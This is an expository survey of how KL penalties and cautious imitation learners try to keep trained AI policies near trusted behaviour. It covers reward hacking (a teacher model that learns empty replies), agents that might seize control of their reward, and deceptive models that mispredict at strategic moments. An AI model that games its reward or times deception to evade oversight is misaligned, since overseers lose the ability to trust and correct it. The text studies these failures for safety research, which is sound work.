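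These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method according to the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The theory suggests setting the strength to the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that this keeps the policy closer to the reference when the proxy tracks the true reward poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so choosing the wrong strength should matter less.

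The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the whole answer counts as one action and a penalty on the probabilities of answers already covers everything the policy does. Experiments in that setting compared only the type of divergence. A chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The distinction returns in long conversations and tool use, where the model's early actions affect what it faces later.

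Constraining visited states also has drawbacks. Designers have to run a policy to measure where it goes, which is fine in a simulator but not in a real chemical plant. The discriminator can also be wrong about rare states, which matter most here. Finally, the penalty depends on what counts as a state. If the recorded state includes the pressure, a policy that always turns the dial up spends time at a level the reference policy reaches once in a million runs, so the penalty is enormous. If the recorded state includes only the latest turn of the dial, the same policy has only doubled the share of turns that go up, and it can burst the tank while staying within a chi-squared budget of 1.

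## When the trusted policy is itself a learned imitation

In the chemical plant, the designers knew exactly how often the reference policy opened the wrong valve, but designers who want a policy to stay close to human behavior don't know the equivalent probabilities for people. Instead, they train a model to predict recorded human behavior and use it as the reference policy. For chatbots, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is often the supervised model, which has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet trained on reward. The designers keep the new policy close to this model and hope that doing so also keeps it close to what people would do.

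Cohen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about total variation, devote most of the same paper to why this hope can fail.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such property. Cohen and colleagues show this with a single action that a policy either takes or doesn't. The trusted policy $\tau$ never takes it. The base policy $\beta$, which imitates $\tau$, takes it with probability $\varepsilon/2$, and so does the proposed policy $\pi$. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1,

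$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\beta) = 0, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\beta) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon/2) \le \varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\tau) = \infty$$

Suppose a plant operator never opens the wrong valve, and a model of the operator opens it one time in a million. The model's error, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\beta)$, is then about a millionth of a nat, which would be very hard to detect. Yet a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat from the model can open the wrong valve up to 9.5% of the time. With the same budget measured from the operator instead, the policy could never open it.

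Training a model to predict people minimizes the divergence in the direction that heavily penalizes giving too little probability to something they do, but hardly penalizes giving a little probability to something they never do. A policy that trains against the model can exploit the second kind of error. A language model also rules out almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that its probabilities for single tokens (words or pieces of words) are usually above zero. This weakens one attraction of KL divergence, which is that it forbids whatever the reference policy rules out.

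### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

More data shrinks these errors in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, a good imitator ought to be unsure. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which considers many candidate models $\nu$ of the demonstrator and gives each a weight $w(\nu)$. The weight rises when the candidate predicts well. The imitator's own prediction is the weighted average:

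$$\xi(a \mid \text{past}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid \text{past})\,\nu(a \mid \text{past})$$

Suppose two candidates have predicted the operator's actions equally well for ten years and differ only about what the operator will do when a certain alarm sounds. The alarm has never sounded, so their relative weights haven't changed. If the second candidate started with a thousandth of the first one's weight, it still has a thousandth when the alarm goes off. The imitator therefore gives a probability of about one in a thousand to whatever the second candidate predicts, even if the operator would never do it.

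The paper's version of this learner is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives every computable model a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so strange behaviour starts with more weight if it is simple to describe.

### The price of switching after something new

The main theorem puts a price on exploiting that leftover weight. Let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time at time $t$, and let $x_{<2t}$ be the history up to then. Let $U_m$ be a utility function, such as total reward, that scores histories of $m$ steps between 0 and 1. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Theorem 1 holds for every such $U_m$ and $E$, and for any value $v$ below the highest expected utility that a policy could reach. Some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility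 above $v$ and satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \Delta \text{ bits}, \qquad \Delta = d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x_{<2t})\big)$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The published bound, $\Delta/\log 2$, is looser but also valid. The result means that after a simple event that has never happened before, a policy can come close to maximizing the utility function while giving only a limited amount of evidence, over all its remaining steps, that the imitator is not in control.

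The proof adds a switch to every candidate model. Take a program that searches for a policy worth more than $v$, and call its result $\pi^*$. For each candidate $\nu$, construct another candidate $\nu'$ that matches $\nu$ until $E$ happens and follows $\pi^*$ from then on. The switch adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program, so $\nu'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier data changes that ratio. When $E$ does happen, the candidates with a switch together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. For every sequence of later actions, therefore,

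$$\xi(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions})$$

The logarithm of the ratio between the two can't exceed $\Delta$ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, can't either.

If $\Delta$ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and a policy that always made the switch would use at most 13.9 nats of its budget, including everything it did afterwards, however long it ran. The policy doesn't have to cause the new event. It can save its budget by copying the imitator until one happens.

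The number of actions the imitator learned from does not appear in $\Delta$. More experience uses up simple events, which raises $K(E)$, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a given time step for the first time is a new event, and there are always round numbers ahead that take little code to write down. The last term in $\Delta$ depends weakly on the history. If the history has a probability of about $2^{-n}$, this term is roughly $\log_2 n$ bits for a policy worth at least half the optimum, or about 40 bits when $n$ is a trillion.

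Whether the near-optimal policy is bad is a separate question. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards, a utility that takes very little code to define. They think it fairly plausible that such an agent could keep its reward near the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward away from people. If so, the theorem applies even when the people in the training data would never do that.

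### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate network rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

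They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty large enough to stop the strategy kept the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, set at 10 nats in four training runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

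The teachers drifted towards empty replies, which tend to draw empty replies from the student. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher could establish this pattern and also switch from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping the student's replies empty, though it used almost all 10 nats trying. In both cases, the teacher used a large share of its nats in the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing uses very few nats.

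*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar way of gaining reward with a small KL penalty in another setting. A model is rewarded when its final answer agrees with the majority of its attempts, and it incurs a KL penalty on every token. Because the reward depends only on the answer, training favours changing the few answer tokens over changing the long reasoning before them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the one from the teacher trained with the smaller budget, or from the untrained base model. The table shows each side's win rate, with margins of error between 2.2 and 5.1 percentage points.

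| | 20 nats vs. base model | 10 nats vs. base model | 20 nats vs. 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 17.7% vs. 82.3% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% vs. 96.0% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token. The switch to empty replies uses up part of the budget only once, and a longer conversation gives the teacher more time to benefit from it. They conclude that developers should consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

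A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not count, that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the silent teacher policy is further from real people's behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it, which is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Mixtral, the base model, may also have learned from blank forms and broken transcripts, in which case some of the probability it gives to silence accurately predicts its training text.

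### How much the theorem and the experiment establish

The argument has four parts: an imitator gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do; reinforcement learning can amplify that probability; policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple; and imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour, above all in new situations. By Cohen and colleagues' own account, the experiment supports all of these except the third. Silence is a simple strategy, but its simplicity doesn't come from being optimal for this reward. The evidence on new situations also looks thin, because the teacher changed its behaviour in its first few replies rather than after an unprecedented event. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of data used to train the imitator, so it leaves the most surprising part of the theorem untested.

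One objection to the theorem is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that it is a formal model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about learners that come closer to it. That reply is fair, but the size of $d$ matters too. A search tree and Bayes' rule would probably take hundreds of bits of code in any ordinary programming language, and 20 nats is only about 29 bits, so the theorem doesn't predict trouble at the budgets in the experiment. It shows that once a budget is large enough to cover that code, collecting more data hardly helps. The silent teacher is a failure that needs a smaller budget, because a very simple habit happened to score well enough.

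Other objections are to staying close to human behaviour at all. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that reward can extend further than behaviour, since a person might sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria through steps that person would not have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, promising only performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic. Their remedy is a more cautious imitator that asks for help when its plausible models disagree. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent itself wary of novel schemes by having it allow for rewards far below any it has seen.

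### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even if the reference policy is perfect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the reward that a policy trains on into its true utility $V$ and an error $X$. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error, or the reward as a whole, is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

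The new policy behaves like the reference almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with a huge error. Suppose the reference exceeds an error of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the new policy raises this to $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy does this 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does this one time in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the reference's probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of $t$.

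The true utility barely changes, because the policy almost always does what the reference would have done. A ratio cap would prevent the unlimited gain, by the same inequality that limits a quantilizer's expected costs. If the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under the penalty instead reaches any level of true utility as the penalty weakens.

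Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually well with one of the models. Using the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare large errors. It's also doubtful that the errors are independent of the true utility. Earlier experiments found that true performance falls when a policy optimizes a reward model too hard, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on the true utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

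### How much current training still uses the penalty

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can verify, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and many developers have dropped the KL penalty towards a predictive base model when they train on such rewards. These rewards are bounded, which rules out the runaway case that Kwa and colleagues describe. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models train with the penalty, but published training recipes no longer fit that description.

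The reasons for removing the KL penalty have little to do with safety. *GLM-5* (2026), a large open-weight model, dropped it from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped it because the policy and the reference didn't fit in memory together. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) writes out the standard objective with the penalty, then sets the penalty's strength to zero, citing recent practice. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) says the case for removing the penalty rests on freer exploration and lower memory use.

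*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still uses the KL penalty, with a corrected estimate of the divergence, and varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. The case for keeping it is stronger when the reward is easier to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping it is risky when a reward model or another language model does the scoring. They propose steering training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely change the reward, and report better results than with a KL penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, where a program can only partly verify the agents' actions. Training them without the penalty raised the reward but worsened performance on separate tests.

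A penalty used in training may also be too weak to have an effect. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty would keep a trained model's reasoning usable by the model it started from. At the default strength of 0.001, the starting model was no better at following the trained model's reasoning, or at taking over partway, than it was with a model trained without the penalty. At 0.1, the trained model's accuracy fell by more than five percentage points.

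Some methods keep a KL term but change the reference policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) measures divergence from the policy that collected the latest training data. This limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not how far it ends up from the policy people originally trusted. GLM-5's last stage pulls the model towards its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills it lost during training, and DeepSeek merges separately trained specialists into its V4 models by a similar method. In both cases, reinforcement learning has already shaped the policies the model is copying.

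### A reference policy with the wrong goal

Suppose the penalty is strong, the anchor stays fixed and the reward has no enormous errors. The reference policy can still have learned the wrong goal. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a simple form, which *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) uses as its starting point:

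$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the new policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result for whole classes of equally rewarded responses. In practice, training often departs from the formula and concentrates on a few of the rewarded responses, but nothing in that process favours the intended goal.

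A CoinRun reference policy might learn by imitating players on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and then run past the coin 95% of the time when it is somewhere else. If getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward on the training levels, a new policy trained to stay close to the reference will run past the coin about as often. Even if the designer noticed the fault and rewarded the coin correctly, the constraint would limit the correction. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, the new policy could go for the coin at most about 55% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take 2.65 nats. Correcting the reference policy's mistake uses as much of the budget as introducing a mistake of the same size would.

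The reference policy's 5% is also ambiguous, because a single probability can't distinguish what the players would really do from the imitator's epistemic uncertainty about a situation missing from its training data.

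## Acting only where all plausible models of the demonstrator agree

Suppose a learner's models of the demonstrator, averaged by weight, give a 5% chance that the demonstrator would go for a moved coin. Every model might predict 5%, or one model with 5% of the total weight might be certain of it while the others rule it out. A learner that keeps the models separate can distinguish these cases and act only where the models agree.

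In the simplest version, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a possible rule for what the demonstrator does, and crosses off every rule that gets a training example wrong. The remaining rules are the version space. The learner answers when they all agree and abstains otherwise. If the demonstrator follows one of the rules on the list and the examples contain no errors, the learner never crosses off the true rule, so any unanimous answer is correct.

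In CoinRun, the learner would keep both "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end". Once the coin moved, it would stop and ask at the first point where the two rules give different moves. Unlike an ensemble, it doesn't rely on separate training runs arriving at different goals, because a version space contains every rule on the list that fits the demonstrations. However, the list must include the true rule, an assumption called realizability.

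### The price of never being wrong

Suppose a plant operator opens a relief valve whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed threshold. The learner has seen the valve stay shut at 40 bar and open at 60. The learner can act below 40 and above 60, but has to ask in between. If the readings come at random from one distribution, the next reading falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier reading on its side. The probability of this at the $t$-th reading is at most $2/t$, so the expected number of questions in a million readings is at most about 28.

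*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes how this generalizes. The number of abstentions depends on the star number, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from it only on that input among these inputs. For thresholds it is 2. If the star number $s$ is finite, the best error-free learner abstains at most about $s \log T$ times in $T$ random examples. If it is infinite, no guarantee of this kind can hold for all distributions. The paper also considers an adversary that inserts inputs among the random ones, and the unanimity rule still makes no mistakes.

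No error-free strategy can answer more often than the unanimity rule, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove. If a strategy gave an answer where two remaining rules disagreed, the true rule could be the one that it went against. They also bound how often the learner answers. With $|F|$ rules and $m$ random examples, the share of new cases it answers is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

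$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the learner answers at least 93% of new cases, at 95% confidence. A learner that adopts any rule that fits and always answers would be wrong in at most about 0.1% of cases, at the same confidence. Avoiding those errors can mean asking about up to 7% of cases. This is because the bound for ordinary learning grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, while the bound for unanimity grows with the number itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that in general the unanimity bound can't be improved much.

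An infinite list can be worse. In one of their examples, the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the two classes. However many points the learner has seen, a new point on either arc lies just outside the polygon that the old ones form, so some line that fits the data still puts it in the other class, and the learner never answers. This is a worst case, but they also prove that coverage is good for straight-line rules when the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

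An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs aren't random draws. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose them. After each "I don't know", the learner receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with $|H|$ rules abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. In the paper's example, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could turn up. Other problems are much harder for a learner that may never be wrong. To learn which of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold, it can have to abstain something like a million times, while a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes.

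Most of these questions are needed only because the learner isn't allowed any mistakes. Suppose a learner has a million candidate rules for a yes-or-no question and may make one mistake, provided it finds out. It could go with the majority whenever at most 1,000 rules disagree, and ask otherwise. Each question then eliminates more than 1,000 rules, so it asks fewer than 1,000 times. If the majority is ever wrong, at most 1,000 rules are left, and asking whenever those rules disagree takes at most 999 more questions. The total is under 2,000 instead of up to 999,999. But this method doesn't suit a designer who worries that a single mistake could be a disaster.

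Human demonstrators don't do the same thing every time, so one surprising action no longer eliminates a rule. Even for a biased coin, the method that Li and colleagues describe needs 738 flips before it predicts how often the coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends unanimity to thresholds when some labels are flipped at random. Its learner gathers a batch of examples and drops only the rules that make clearly more errors than the best one. The expected number of mistakes then stays below a constant, and the number of abstentions grows roughly as $\log^2 T$.

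### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a version for stochastic demonstrators in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, which let the imitator start over after a mistake. Here the imitator starts untrained and has no separate training phase. At each step, it either acts or asks the demonstrator to act.

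The imitator starts with a finite or countable set of demonstrator models. Each model $\pi$ has a prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1. After a history $h$, its posterior weight is

$$w(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\pi) \prod_{k:\ \text{demonstrator acted}} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Only actions that the demonstrator chose count as evidence. The imitator then ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. The $n$-th model belongs to it if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the first $n$ models:

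$$w(\pi_n \mid h) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h)$$

A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability $\theta$:

$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi_\alpha(a \mid h)$$

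Suppose there are three models and two actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.005.

| | Posterior weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest | | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imitator takes A with probability 0.1, takes B with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.8. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and take A about 86% of the time, without asking. If $\alpha$ were 0.02, Model 3 would drop out of the top set, the minimum probabilities of A and B would be 0.8 and 0.1, and the imitator would ask only 10% of the time.

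The overall probability of an action includes the demonstrator's choices when the imitator asks. If Model 1 is the true one, the imitator takes B itself 10% of the time, and the demonstrator takes B in a tenth of the 80% of cases where the imitator asks. B therefore happens 18% of the time, compared with 10% if the demonstrator acted alone. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. This cap is at most 2 and approaches 1 as queries become rare. An action that the demonstrator never takes keeps a probability of zero. But as with the pressure dial, small increases can multiply over many steps.

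### What the theorems guarantee

Everything depends on the true model staying in the top set. If its prior weight is $w$, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

If $w$ is one in 1,000 and $\alpha$ is one in 100,000, this is 99%. The bound holds because one divided by the true model's posterior weight never rises on average, whatever the environment does. It starts at $1/w$, so its chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. Until it does, the true model's weight is above $\alpha$, so the model stays in the top set.

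Their bound on queries, for a set of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the query probability has to shrink, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would still query the demonstrator about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound grows quickly as the true model's prior weight falls. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, halving both makes the bound about 16 times larger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which would usually raise the true model's weight greatly.

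The result that matters most for safety is about unlikely events. Suppose an event would have probability $p$ within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time. While the true model stays in the top set, the event's probability under the imitator has an upper bound that goes to zero as $p$ does. This needs the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. For very small $p$, the bound is roughly

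$$\frac{t^2 S}{\left(\ln (1/p)\right)^3}$$

where $S$ is the right-hand side of the query bound. The guarantee covers every event, so it is objective-free like the quantilizer's, but it is far weaker, because $p$ enters the bound only through its logarithm.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with an invented travel agency, where an employee has three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the employee decides on four features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Clients like variety, so the employee chooses each feature at random, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. Twelve such probabilities describe the employee completely, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models.

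A client quits if the recommendations so far make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. One restaurant without a Michelin star is enough to lose a client who always wants a star. The lowest-probability rule prevents this as long as the top set includes a model in which the client always gets a star, because the imitator then gives zero probability to recommending a restaurant without one.

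With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients want a restaurant in about three steps out of eight, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, it was still cautious. The models in the top set assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one combination of features for the second client, so the imitator chose that combination unaided only 11% of the time.

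The imitator did much better here than the theorems guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the upper bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The bound on unlikely events helps over the whole run only if the event's probability under the employee is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. So the theorems show that an imitator can become both safe and independent in the long run, but they don't give a usable estimate of how many questions it will ask. The example is also favourable, because the true model is on a short list and most wrong models soon make visibly wrong predictions.

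### A reference policy that is never too permissive

The same imitator can serve as the reference policy for a reinforcement learner. Cohen and colleagues propose it as the remedy for the failure of ordinary imitators in that role. Let $\mu$ be the true demonstrator and $\nu_\alpha$ the lowest-probability imitator. While $\mu$ is in the top set, $\nu_\alpha$ gives every action at most the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Replacing $\mu$ with $\nu_\alpha$ can then only increase the ratio inside the logarithm, so for any policy $\pi$,

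$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Any policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the real demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator never does.

Taking the minimum also removes the opening that a policy could exploit after something new happened, because adding a model to a minimum, unlike an average, can't raise any probability. A strange model can block a harmless action, but it can't enable one that the true model rules out.

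The constraint can be so strict that no policy satisfies it. In the example with three models, a policy that always takes A has a divergence of 0.11 nats from Model 1 but 2.3 nats from the imitator. Splitting choices evenly minimizes the divergence from the imitator, but the minimum is still 1.6 nats, so every policy that always acts exceeds a budget of 1 nat. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to choose, ideally with a person available to take over. If the designers assign zero value to an interrupted task, the policy has an incentive to act whenever its budget allows.

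The theorem gives designers only the protection that a KL budget from the real demonstrator would give, so the new policy can still make the operator's rare mistakes far more common.

### The dispute over how many questions it takes

A single strange model can at worst force a query, but a large number of them could force many queries. This was the main subject of a discussion in February 2021, when the imitator's first author announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The participants worried about deceptive models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some goal of their own.

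Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered a hard case. There are $N$ models, one of them right, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At each decision, one model or group of models gives a wrong prediction, and the learner can't tell in advance where the errors will come:

- At one decision, all $N-1$ wrong models predict the same catastrophic action.
- At each of the other decisions, only one wrong model dissents, and it treats the correct action as catastrophic.

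A cautious learner can't tell the decisions apart beforehand, so it has to ask a question at all $N$ of them. The number of questions then grows in proportion to one over the prior probability of the true model. Christiano thought this probability was likely to be below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a model of a person, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

Cohen agreed that no better guarantee was possible in this case, and said that the one in the paper was worse, but found the case far-fetched. At first, most wrong models would be wrong about ordinary things, so each observation would eliminate a large share of them, and the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of one over the prior. Later, the remaining rivals would mostly be models that could predict well and were wrong on purpose, so the important quantity would be their weight relative to the true model's.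 Christiano replied that if the method relies on this, someone should turn it into a theorem.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a voting rule that makes the comparison explicit for two actions, 0 and 1, and demonstrators who don't act at random. The designers assume that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that all deceptive models together have a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. They discard every model with a weight below $\delta$. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving models that predict actions 0 and 1. The learner takes action 0 if $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$ or if no surviving model predicts 1. It takes action 1 if $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$ or if no surviving model predicts 0. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

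A lead of more than $\varepsilon$ means that the result would be the same without the deceptive models. When the learner asks early on, the vote is nearly tied, so the answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. This can happen about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ times before the total falls to around $\varepsilon$. After that, each question eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least $\delta$, so about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more questions are enough:

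$$\text{queries} \;\approx\; \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and deceptive models have a combined weight of one in 10,000, Kosoy's rule needs about 113 questions, while requiring unanimity could take almost a million. However, the learner no longer stops whenever any plausible model disagrees. Kosoy's rule also assumes that any predictor built only from non-deceptive models is safe, though Kosoy had pointed out earlier in the same discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless model.

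Christiano accepted that the rule settled the question for demonstrators who don't act at random, and guessed that about $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ queries would be enough for those who do. The remaining disagreement was about the size of $\varepsilon/\delta$.

### How much weight deceptive models have

Christiano thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ could well be $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) or more. If a good model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would be surprising for the shortest honest model and the shortest deceptive one to have almost exactly the same length. Each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, so the number of questions would become unworkable if the deceptive model were even 100 bits shorter than the honest one.

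Cohen instead expected the honest model to be shorter. A deceptive model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano replied in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole, because a short program can contain a longer one by generating it and then running it. Christiano added that if Cohen's argument worked, designers wouldn't need a cautious imitator and could use the shortest model that fits. Cohen said that this was the likelier possibility, and that the imitator was worth studying in case it was wrong.

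Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when deceptive models would make their wrong predictions. If many do so at the same moment, one question to the demonstrator eliminates all of them. Cohen expected this to happen fairly often, because some moments offer much more influence than others and no single model gains by helping to use up the demonstrator's patience. Christiano thought a capable deceptive model would avoid a crowded moment, since the learner would almost certainly ask then. He argued that if there are a billion such models and the learner can ask only a billion questions, people should expect a loss at least as large as the billionth-best opportunity for deception would cause.

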